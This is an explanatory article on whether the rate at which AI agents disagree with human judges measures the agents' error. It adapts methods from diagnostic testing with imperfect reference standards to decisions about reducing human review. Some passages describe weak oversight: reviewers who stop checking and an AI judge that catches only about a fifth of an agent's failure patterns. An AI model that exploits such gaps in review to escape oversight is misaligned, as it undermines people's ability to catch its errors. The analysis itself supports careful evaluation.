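# Does disagreement between AI agents and human judges measure the agent's error?

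## Why are AI agents compared with human judges, and what is wrong with treating the humans as correct?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages, changing a record or issuing a payment. Organisations use agents for decisions that people used to make, such as whether to refund a customer, pay an insurance claim or, in a pilot in Utah, renew a prescription. At first a person usually checks every decision. This takes time, and someone eventually has to decide whether the checks can stop.

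The evidence for that step is often a *human comparison sample*, a set of cases that both the agent and one or more people have decided. The *disagreement rate* is the share of those cases in which the agent and the human judge decide differently. If it is low, say 4%, people tend to conclude that the agent errs about 4% of the time and that review adds little. This conclusion assumes that the human judge was right in every case, though people seldom say so. Medical researchers have studied for decades what happens when such an assumption fails, because they often have only an older, fallible test to compare a new one against.

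### How agreement becomes a reason for less review

One way to collect the sample is shadow mode, in which the agent works on real cases alongside the existing process but its answers have no effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, ranks shadow mode as the most important discipline in a first 90-day project because it exposes missing data and fragile integrations before anybody depends on the agent. The other way is review, in which the agent drafts and a person approves, edits or rejects the draft. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording such work, with shadow, trial and production modes. How often people override or reject the agent's work is part of the evidence for moving it from one mode to the next.

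*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) uses agreement with a person to decide whether an agent may go live. The person decides each case without seeing the agent's answer, and the procedure labels the case "Human-Required" if the two answers differ. The coefficient is the share of cases without that label, and the agent may go live once the coefficient reaches a target, for example 0.8. In the paper's single case study, the system scored 0.45 in early attempts and went live at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. The procedure has no step for checking which answers were correct, either in the 15% of cases where the two differed or in the 85% where they agreed. An agent that repeats a person's mistake therefore scores higher than one that gets the same case right.

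Practitioners use cruder versions of this comparison. *The Autonomy Dial* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for product teams, claims that if people accept more than 90% of an agent's suggestions unchanged, "the human is adding friction without adding value". This doesn't follow, because a human who changes only one suggestion in twelve still adds a great deal of value if each change prevents a serious mistake.

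A high acceptance rate can also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) promote an agent skill by skill, when the share of its outputs that need human correction falls below a threshold and a named person authorises the change. They concede that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a careless reviewer, and they recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting test cases. Shadow mode with a blind human judge avoids this problem, but it does not address honest human mistakes.

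### How much autonomy agents already have

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. It describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. People usually compare a sample of an agent's decisions with human judgments to help decide whether the user can move from approving each action to observing.

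Many users already let AI agents work without approving each action. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through their public programming interface. Most stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience.

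On the programming interface, 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the classifier, itself a Claude model, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, customers may review results later without Anthropic being able to observe it.

The same study shows that human interruptions are a poor measure of agent error. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A more likely explanation than a near doubling of errors is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when they see a need, though they may also bring harder tasks. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in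 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

For much of the work, there is no human decision to compare with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

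Software is easy to check because one can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. This difficulty is the main reason people compare agents with human judges. Most insurance claims, for example, have no answer key, so an experienced claims handler's decision is the closest substitute.

### What a disagreement may mean

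If an agent and a person each approve or refuse the same requests, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Human refuses | Human approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent refuses** | a | b |
| **Agent approves** | c | d |

The disagreement rate is (b + c) / (a + b + c + d). *Agent error* is the share of cases the agent decides wrongly by the standard the decision has to meet, and *human error* is the same share for the human. Neither can be calculated from the table, because it doesn't record the right answers.

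Scoring an agent requires a *reference standard*, which is whatever the evaluator treats as the right answer. A *gold standard* is a reference standard without error. With a gold standard in the columns, the table gives the agent's *sensitivity* (the share of requests needing a refusal that it refuses), its *specificity* (the share of the other requests that it lets through), and the *prevalence* (the share of all requests that need a refusal).

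The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, gives an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Of 220 patients, 44 are positive on both the new test and the reference standard, 168 are negative on both, one is positive only on the new test, and seven are positive only on the reference standard. The new test's sensitivity is therefore 44/51, or 86.3%, and its specificity is 168/169, or 99.4%. If another fallible test replaces the reference standard and the counts are the same, the percentages are too, but the FDA wants them called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" because "agreement is not a measure of 'correctness.'" The eight disagreements, 3.6% of the cases, can then no longer be assumed to be errors of the new test.

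When an agent is compared with a human, a case in cell b or c can mean that the agent is wrong, or that the human missed a line in the file or misapplied the policy. Both answers may also be acceptable, as when the rules leave a small goodwill refund to the handler's discretion. With more than two options, the agent and the human can both be wrong in different ways. Treating the human as correct counts all of these cases as agent errors.

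The agreements in cells a and d can also be mistakes. If the agent and the human both approve a request that they should have refused, they make a *shared error*, which counts as agreement. Shared errors make the agent look better than it is, while human mistakes that the agent avoids make it look worse, so the bias can go in either direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias in medical imaging research, explains that an imperfect reference can raise or lower a scan's measured accuracy, depending on whether the scan and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

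### The same problem in medicine

Tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, show the problem with treating a reference standard as correct. The first gold standard, dating from the 1970s, was to grow the bacterium in a laboratory culture. Tests that copy and detect the bacterium's genetic material came into use in the 1990s, according to *Addressing Challenges in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection*. They find many infections that culture misses. An evaluator who scored such a test against culture would therefore count some correctly detected infections as false positives.

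Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have an infection. Culture detects 70 of them, the new test detects the same 70 and 25 more, and neither gives a false positive. Measured against culture, the new test has a sensitivity of 100% (70 of 70) and a specificity of 97.3% (905 of 930). Its true sensitivity is 95% and its true specificity is 100%. The two tests disagree on 2.5% of people, while the new test is wrong about 0.5% and culture about 3%. The disagreement rate is five times the new test's error rate, and every disagreement is an infection that culture missed. The comparison does not reveal the five infections that both tests miss.

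An evaluator who had only the comparison would not know this. The FDA observes that agreement is poor when the new test is better than the old one, and also when the old test is fairly accurate and the new one is not. No statistical method can distinguish these cases from that comparison. The difficulty is worst when the new method is supposed to be an improvement, as it would be for an AI agent that decides more carefully than overworked staff.

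Another source of bias the FDA names is using the new test's own result to establish the truth, which tends to favour the new test. A reviewer who reads the agent's draft before deciding introduces this bias, because the agent's answer has already influenced the reviewer's. Disagreement in review therefore measures something different from disagreement in blind shadow mode, and the two should not be pooled.

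Researchers have not run short of remedies. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, sorted the methods into four groups, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, updated the survey with 209 articles. The main families carry over to agents fairly directly:

- **Correct for a known error rate.** If earlier studies have established how often the human judges miss a needed refusal or refuse wrongly, algebra can adjust the agent's figures. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists three such corrections. All of them assume *conditional independence*: once the true answer is known, one judge's mistakes carry no information about the other's.
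- **Combine several references.** A *composite reference* merges several imperfect judgements by a fixed rule, for example a majority of three reviewers. A panel that discusses each case is the less mechanical version. The agent's own answer has to stay out of it.
- **Model the truth as unobserved.** A *latent class model* estimates every judge's error rates at once from the pattern of their answers. Its weakness is that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates.
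- **Validate against later outcomes.** Here the evaluator stops looking for the right answer at the time of the decision and asks what followed. Did the patient come to harm, or did the customer win an appeal? Rutjes and colleagues think this more fruitful than accuracy statistics where no acceptable reference exists.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found 51 statistical methods for a milder problem, in which a gold standard exists but is too costly or invasive to use on everyone. This may well be the more common situation for agents. A senior expert with the full file and an afternoon to review it can still be wrong, but is probably much closer to a gold standard than a handler with three minutes. An organisation can afford to use that expert for some cases.

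There is still no settled method for doing this, and few of the methods in the 2019 review had been used clinically. White, Langendam and colleagues studied the related question of when a new test should replace the old standard. For *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, they screened 5,396 studies and included 13, and in August 2026 they were still calling for formal guidance.

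### How often is the agent wrong, and is it worse than people?

Someone deciding about autonomy may want to know the agent's absolute error, meaning how often it is wrong. Or the question may be about relative error: whether the agent is wrong more often than the people it would replace. The two need different evidence. Let A be the number of cases in which only the agent is wrong, H the number in which only the human is wrong, S the number of shared errors and N the number of all cases. With two options and one right answer per case:

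- agent error = (A + S) / N
- human error = (H + S) / N
- disagreement rate = (A + H) / N
- agent error − human error = (A − H) / N

Shared errors cancel out in the last line, so we can tell whether the agent is better or worse than the human by checking only who was right in the cases where they differ.

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the agent alone is wrong 10 times and the human alone 30 times. They disagree in 4% of cases, and the agent's error rate is two percentage points lower than the human's. If they share no errors, the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the human in 3%. If they also make the same error in 100 of the other cases, the figures are 11% and 13%, but the disagreements are identical.

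The FDA is more cautious about what the disagreements can show. In its view, settling them with a reference standard reveals which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is correct for sensitivity and specificity, which depend on how many of the agreed cases should be refused. The difference in overall error can be calculated, however, if whoever settles the disagreements makes no mistakes. This difference weights wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, though in medicine or lending they are seldom equally bad.

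In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) propose that evaluators concentrate on the cases where two tests disagree and settle them with a "fair umpire", which may make mistakes but must not favour either test. The umpire can be a later event, such as the patient's response to treatment. For agents, fairness is the harder condition to meet, because a colleague trained from the same manual may favour the human and a second language model may favour the agent.

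Comparing the agent's error rate with people's makes sense when the agent would take over work that people now do. It also makes sense when deciding whether to remove human review, at least where the reviewer's answer always prevails, because review then prevents the A errors and introduces the H errors. But an agent that errs in 11% of cases is not safe just because people err in 13%, and a regulator who must cap the number of wrongly renewed prescriptions needs the agent's absolute error rate. To estimate that rate, somebody has to check cases on which the agent and human agreed. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone.

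## What can a disagreement rate alone say about the agent's error rate?

Getting from a disagreement rate to the agent's error rate takes two more numbers: how often the human is wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same case. The relation follows from the counts A, H and S. Adding agent error to human error gives (A + H + 2S) / N, which includes every shared error twice. The disagreement rate, (A + H) / N, includes none of them. For decisions with two options and one right answer, therefore:

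- disagreement rate = agent error + human error − 2 × shared error

Here, shared error is measured as a share of all cases, S / N. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, derives the same equation for programs that sort phrases into categories such as "fruit" or "vehicle". The equation is useful because counting agreements doesn't require an answer key, while counting errors does. But two judges give only one equation with three unknowns. Three judges give four equations with seven unknowns, so adding judges doesn't help unless the evaluator also assumes something about how their errors are related.

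The same disagreement rate can imply different error rates for the agent, depending on who was wrong. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports an evaluation in which a person and a language model each labelled 60 records with the permissions an AI agent should have. They differed on at least one permission in 20 records. A later review judged the human wrong in 10 of those, the model wrong in eight, and two ambiguous. If the human is assumed to be correct, the model's error rate is 33% of records. Based on the review, it is 13% (eight of 60), plus any errors the two labellers shared in the 40 records where they agreed.

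### The range that a disagreement rate allows

Suppose that the evaluator knows the human's error rate but not the number of shared errors. Whenever the agent is wrong, either it disagrees with the human or the human is wrong too, so agent error cannot exceed the disagreement rate plus human error. By the same reasoning, human error cannot exceed disagreement plus agent error, and disagreement cannot exceed the two error rates together. Combining these gives:

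- |disagreement rate − human error| ≤ agent error ≤ disagreement rate + human error

If an agent and human judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the humans are wrong on 100, the agent may have made anywhere from 0 to 200 errors. It made none if the disagreements are all human mistakes that it avoided. It made 200 if it was wrong in every disagreement and also repeated all 100 human mistakes. A 10% disagreement rate and a 10% human error rate therefore fit any agent error rate from 0 to 20%.

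*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives the same range for a medical test. When the new test disagrees with the reference on 10% of patients, and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the new test's sensitivity and specificity can both lie anywhere from 80% to 100%. Obradović proves that bounds of this kind are the narrowest the data allow without further assumptions. Comparing 100,000 cases instead of 1,000 measures the disagreement rate more precisely, but the error rate can still lie anywhere from 0 to 20%.

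The width of the range for the agent's error rate is twice the smaller of the human error rate and the disagreement rate. If people err in 1% of cases and the agent disagrees with them in 10%, the agent's error rate is between 9% and 11%, so the disagreement rate is a good estimate of it. If people err in 10% of cases and the agent disagrees with them in only 1%, the range is still 9% to 11%, because the agent repeats most of their errors. Treating disagreement as error would then understate the agent's error rate by a factor of about ten.

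Evaluators seldom report such ranges. Of the seven correction methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found, only the one by Emerson and colleagues gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single figure. All of this assumes that somebody has measured how often the human is wrong. Without that measurement, a low disagreement rate is compatible with almost any agent error rate.

### When disagreement understates the agent's error

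Rearranging the identity gives the direction of the bias:

- disagreement rate − agent error = human error − 2 × shared error

The disagreement rate therefore understates the agent's error rate exactly when the agent repeats more than half of the human's mistakes, and overstates it when the agent repeats fewer than half. At one half, the two rates are equal, because the human mistakes that the agent avoids raise disagreement relative to agent error by as much as the ones it repeats lower it.

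The table shows an agent that is always wrong in 8% of cases, next to a human who is wrong in 10%.

| Share of the human's mistakes that the agent repeats | Shared error | Disagreement rate | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 8% |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 13% | 8% |
| Half | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Three quarters | 7.5% | 3% | 8% |

The disagreement rate understates the agent's error rate only if the agent repeats more than half of the human's mistakes, which is far more than chance would produce. If the agent's errors were independent of the human's, this agent would repeat only 8% of the human's mistakes, and the disagreement rate would be well above its error rate. Whether agents and humans share mistakes often enough is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.

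According to Obradović, Deneef showed in 1987 that a new medical test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the reference's, and that it can look better if the errors are positively correlated. Valenstein concluded in 1990 that "highly correlated" errors make a test look too good, but did not define the phrase. Obradović defines it as a tendency to wrongly agree, meaning that when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This is the same one-half threshold, applied separately to the sick and the healthy. If the tendency holds for both groups in his example, the range of possible error rates narrows from 0–20% to 10–20%, so the error rate can no longer be lower than the disagreement rate. If it holds only for the sick, the range is 5–20%.

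Obradović's main application is BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test. Its evaluators compared it with PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, and found that it missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive on PCR. PCR misses infected people too, often because the swab picked up no virus, and a second swab from the same nostril is then likely to pick up none either. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive. Out of 100 infected people, PCR then finds 90, and the antigen test misses about 14 of those. The antigen test must also have missed at least six of the ten whom PCR missed, because it gave very few positive results to people with a negative PCR. Its true miss rate is therefore between 20% and 23.9%, well above the 15.4% measured against PCR.

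### The correction for independent errors

A single estimate requires an assumption about shared errors. The simplest is that the agent is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the human is wrong. Shared error is then agent error multiplied by human error, and solving the identity for agent error gives:

- agent error = (disagreement rate − human error) / (1 − 2 × human error)

With 12% disagreement and 5% human error, the agent's error comes out at 7 / 0.9, or 7.8%.

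The formula is a special case of one that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that positive results come from two sources, sick people whom the test detects and healthy people whom it wrongly flags. Solving for the true prevalence gives:

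- true prevalence = (share of positive results + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an agent, the "disease" is an error and a positive test result is a human disagreement. A blind human who is right disagrees with the agent when it is wrong and agrees when it is right. If the human's errors are independent of the agent's, the human's sensitivity and specificity as a detector of agent errors are both 1 − human error, and the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes the one above.

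*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula in the opposite direction. The paper trains a small model to mark other models' answers as right or wrong, and tests it against marks from a large language model. People disagreed with the large model's marks in 2.5% of a checked sample. The paper uses this rate to convert the small model's accuracy against the large model into an estimate of its accuracy against people, so a score of 95% becomes 92.75%. The conversion is valid only if the small model matches the large one equally often whether or not people agree with the large one. This may not hold, because the small model learned from the large one's marks, but the paper reports that its data fit the assumption. The calculation also uses human marks as the standard, but misreadings by the human markers caused 19% of the disagreements, slightly more than the 17% caused by the large model's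 misreadings.

If the human is wrong half the time, the denominator is zero and disagreements carry no information about the agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction for scores that AI judges give to other models, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when fallible humans mark a model's answers, the sampling variance is multiplied by roughly one over the square of the denominator. In the formula for blind judges, a human error rate of 10% multiplies the variance by about 1.6, and a rate of 25% by four.

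Uncertainty about the human's error rate adds to this and can easily be the larger source. In an East African survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV. An evaluator who estimates human error from a few dozen checked decisions should expect a similar problem, and more agent–human comparisons will not reduce the uncertainty that comes from that estimate.

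The symmetrical formula also applies only when the human judges without seeing the agent's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may overlook many errors while rarely objecting to a correct answer, so the evaluator needs the general formula, with separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that reviews a transaction agent in production and catches only about a fifth of the agent's known failure patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of the agent's turns and never flags a good one, the corrected error rate is around 50%. The paper offers this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, because it measured the share of failure patterns the judge catches, not the share of bad turns. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an error rate of zero even if the agent made many errors.

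### What a negative result means

The correction gives a negative number whenever people err more often than the agent disagrees with them. If the errors are independent and the human is right more than half the time, this can happen only by chance, because the disagreement rate should be at least as high as the human's error rate. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible values as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity cannot have produced the data, either because the figures are wrong or because they come from a population too different from the one under study.

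One common response is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does this in its formula for estimating how many people have antibodies against a disease. This is reasonable in an antibody survey, because a slightly negative estimate usually means that few people have been infected. For an agent it could be a serious mistake, because a negative estimate has a third possible explanation, which is that the agent and the human share errors.

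Suppose that people err in 10% of cases and the agent disagrees with them in 4%. The correction then gives an agent error rate of −7.5%, which is impossible. The agent can avoid a human mistake only by disagreeing with it, so it avoided mistakes in at most 4% of cases and repeated them in at least 6%. Its error rate is therefore between 6% and 14%, and an evaluator who rounded the estimate up to zero would wrongly report a flawless agent. Before relying on this range, the evaluator should check that the gap between 4% and 10% isn't sampling noise and that the 10% applies to these cases. If the 10% came from harder cases or more hurried people, the human error rate in this sample may be lower, and the corrected estimate may no longer be negative.

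A positive result does not show that the agent's and the human's errors are independent, because the disagreement rate can exceed the human's error rate even when shared errors are common.

### Decisions with more than two options

A claims handler can often pay, refuse or ask for more documents. Some shared errors then show up as disagreements, and the identity becomes:

- disagreement rate = agent error + human error − 2 × (both wrong, same answer) − (both wrong, different answers)

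Suppose that in 1,000 claims the agent is wrong on 80 and the human on 100, including 40 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 25 of those 40 and different wrong answers on the other 15, they disagree on 115 claims. With only two options, the same error counts would produce 100 disagreements. When there are more than two options, the one-half rule must therefore count a human mistake half as much if the agent makes a different mistake on that claim as it would if the agent made the same one.

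The range for agent error remains valid with more than two options, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the number of options. If several answers are acceptable, the upper limit still holds, provided that an answer acceptable from one judge is equally acceptable from the other. The lower limit can fail, because two people can disagree about a goodwill refund without either being wrong.

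In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate an image or text classifier's accuracy without an answer key by training other models to check it and counting disagreements as errors. A single checking model tends to repeat the classifier's mistakes, which makes the classifier look too accurate, so they train a group of models and push them to disagree with the classifier on the cases it probably got wrong. If a photograph shows an object that was absent from the training data, all the models may be wrong, but their guesses differ, and that disagreement still exposes the classifier's error. This requires more than two possible answers, because with only two, all wrong answers are the same. On photographs from wildlife cameras, one version of the method cut the error in the accuracy estimate by at least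 70% compared with earlier methods.

### An example with rare refusals

Overall rates hide which kind of mistake each judge makes, and this matters most when one kind of case is rare. Suppose that 2% of requests to an agent need a refusal. The agent has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and the human has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Within each class of request, their errors are independent. In 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 need a refusal, the comparison would on average look like this:

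| | Human refuses | Human approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent refuses** | 1,549 (1,520 need a refusal) | 1,331 (380 need a refusal) |
| **Agent approves** | 2,991 (80 need a refusal) | 94,129 (20 need a refusal) |

The agent misses 100 needed refusals and wrongly refuses 980 requests, an error rate of 1.1%. The human misses 400 and wrongly refuses 2,940, an error rate of 3.3%. They disagree on 4.3% of requests, which is about four times the agent's error rate. The human is wrong in about three quarters of those disagreements.

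An evaluator who treats the human as correct would get an even more misleading figure for sensitivity. The human refused 4,540 requests and the agent refused 1,549 of those, so the agent's apparent sensitivity is 34%. The agent seems to let through two of every three requests that it ought to refuse, when it really lets through one in twenty. The apparent figure is so low because 65% of the human's refusals are false alarms. There are 49 harmless requests for every one that needs a refusal, so even a 3% false alarm rate produces more wrong refusals than right ones. The agent approves nearly all of the harmless requests that the human refused, and the evaluator counts each approval as a miss. The apparent specificity of 98.6% is close to the true figure.

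The same agent and the same human would produce an apparent sensitivity of 83% if 20% of requests needed a refusal. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* examines this dependence on prevalence for a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity, judged against a reference with 90% for both. If their errors are independent, those figures imply an apparent sensitivity of 50% when 10% of cases are positive and 68% when 30% are. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable expert readings similarly make a medical test look worse, by an amount that varies with prevalence. Apparent sensitivities from two organisations, or from two months with different mixes of requests, are therefore not comparable.

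Shared errors can raise a test's apparent sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which 20% of patients have the disease, the reference detects only half of them and raises no false alarms, and the new test detects 80%. If the errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 96%. These figures imply that, in the correlated case, the new test misclassifies 12% of all patients but disagrees with the reference on 15%. The disagreement rate therefore overstates the test's error rate, even though the apparent sensitivity calculated from the same data overstates how well it detects the disease.

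### Correcting each class separately

The agent's and human's errors can be independent within each class without being independent overall, and *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for confusing the two. In the refusal example, the agent and human share 49 errors, but multiplying their overall error rates predicts 36. The simple correction still comes close, giving an agent error rate of 1.05% when the true rate is 1.08%.

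The simple correction does much worse when the agent and the human both find the same class of requests difficult. Suppose that 10% of requests need a refusal, that the agent and the human each miss half of these, and that each wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Each is wrong in 5.9% of cases, and they disagree in 6.8%. The correction puts the agent's error rate at 1.0%, about a sixth of the true rate, even though their errors are independent within each class. This happens because most of the human's mistakes are on requests that need a refusal, and the agent misses half of those.

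It is safer to correct each class separately. If errors are independent within each class and the evaluator knows how often the human refuses a harmless request, then, with every count expressed as a share of all requests:

- agent sensitivity = (both refuse − human false alarm rate × agent refuses) / (human refuses − human false alarm rate)

In the refusal example, the formula gives (1.549% − 3% × 2.88%) / (4.54% − 3%), which recovers the agent's true sensitivity of 95%. Staquet and colleagues derived the formula, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares it with another correction by Brenner. A matching formula gives the agent's specificity from the rate at which the human misses needed refusals.

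When refusals are rare, however, a small change in the human's assumed false alarm rate greatly changes the estimate of the agent's sensitivity. If the evaluator assumes a rate of 2.5% instead of 3%, the estimate falls from 95% to 72%. At 3.5% it becomes 139%, which is impossible. Measuring a 3% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 4,500 requests known to be harmless.

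Dropping the independence assumption increases the uncertainty further. Even if the human's sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, Obradović's bounds put the agent's overall error in the refusal example between 1.0% and 4.9%, and its sensitivity between 0 and 97.5%. The sensitivity could be 0 because the 1,549 requests that both refused could all be harmless. If a careful check showed that 1,520 of those refusals were right, the range for the agent's sensitivity would narrow to 76% to 96%.

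## How unreliable are human judges, and is it enough for an agent to match them?

Every correction in the previous section needs a figure for human error, and few organisations have measured one. Getting a second person's decision on the same cases is much easier. If each case has one right answer, at least one of the two people must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two claims handlers who disagree on 20% of claims have an average error rate of at least 10%.

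This is only a lower limit, because it leaves out shared errors. A single estimate again requires an assumption. If there are two options, and the two people's errors are independent and equally frequent, then:

- human–human disagreement = 2 × human error × (1 − human error)

A disagreement rate of 20% then implies a human error rate of about 11%.

### How far experts differ on the work agents do

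Software maintainers often reject work that their own projects have accepted. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects whether they would accept 296 code changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. To see how consistent such decisions are, it also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted only about 68% of the human-written ones.

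Not all of these rejections are mistakes. The issues were old, and the maintainers had to work without the automated checks they normally use. On average they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. Some maintainers may also have recognised a change their project had merged, which would make 68% too high. Every human change in the sample had already been accepted once, so the figure doesn't measure how often a second maintainer would accept a change that the first had rejected.

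METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section, assuming that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the agent's changes are good. The human rate is also imprecise because it is based on 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%, which would put the agent's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

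Experts differ about as much on other professional work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from each occupation to compare unlabelled work by people and AI models. A comparison took more than an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time.

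The automated grader's error rate could exceed the experts' by more than the five-point gap in agreement. If every comparison had two possible outcomes, one of them right, and all errors were independent, the experts would be wrong in about 18% of comparisons and the automated grader in about 25%. These figures are only an illustration, because the experts could also declare a tie. They also judged style and relevance as well as correctness, so some of their disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

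In a third comparison, from *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), people judged the agents themselves. Two annotators read records of failed attempts by AI agents and marked which of 17 kinds of error each record contained, such as repeating a step without making progress. A language model did the same. Across 42 records, or 714 yes-or-no decisions, the two annotators agreed with each other 86.8% of the time, and the model agreed with them 88.0% of the time on average.

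Most of this agreement comes from decisions where neither person marked an error. The published figures imply that both people marked an error in 57 decisions and only one did in 94, so they agreed on only 38% of the decisions where at least one of them marked an error.

The model agreed with the first annotator 91.5% of the time and with the second 84.5%, a large difference that its average doesn't show. When three judges answer yes or no and are not unanimous, exactly one disagrees with the other two. The three agreement rates imply that this was the first annotator in 22 decisions, the model in 39 and the second annotator in 72. The model therefore agrees with people slightly more than they agree with each other mainly because the second annotator often disagreed with both other judges. That annotator may have been careless, but the agreement rates would be the same if that annotator was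 the most careful of the three and the model and the first annotator made many of the same mistakes.

### The measured error rate depends on the reference

Scoring people against an established set of answers may not avoid this problem, because their measured accuracy can depend on which set is used. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The students' unaided accuracy was 60.4% when scored against the labels in the public repository that supplied the images. The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing those labels. The students' unaided accuracy was 78.4% when scored against this panel's answers.

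The drop in the students' error rate from 40% to 22% can't be attributed to better answers alone, because the set of images also changed. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and the second score covers only the other 27. The panel judged that 21 of those 27 show the disease, so a student who answered "diseased" every time would have scored 77.8%.

The two changes together raised the students' accuracy on decisions made with the classifier's help from 65.3% to 80.8%. Based on the paper's counts, leaving out the indeterminate images accounts for about 12 points of the rise, and the panel's new labels for five of the remaining images account for under four. Most of the students' apparent errors were therefore on images that the panel could not clearly label either. Before they saw the classifier's answer, the students matched the repository's label on about 44% of those images,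 slightly worse than chance.

The choice of reference also affected how useful the AI seemed. The classifier improved students' accuracy by a statistically significant 4.9 points when measured against the repository's labels, but by 2.4 points against the panel's, which was not significant in the main analysis. The students had gained most on the indeterminate images, where the classifier, which the researchers had trained on other labels from the same repository, moved them towards the repository's labels. Even on the same 27 images, the share of cases in which students accepted a wrong AI answer fell from 11.4% to 7.8% when the panel's labels replaced the repository's.

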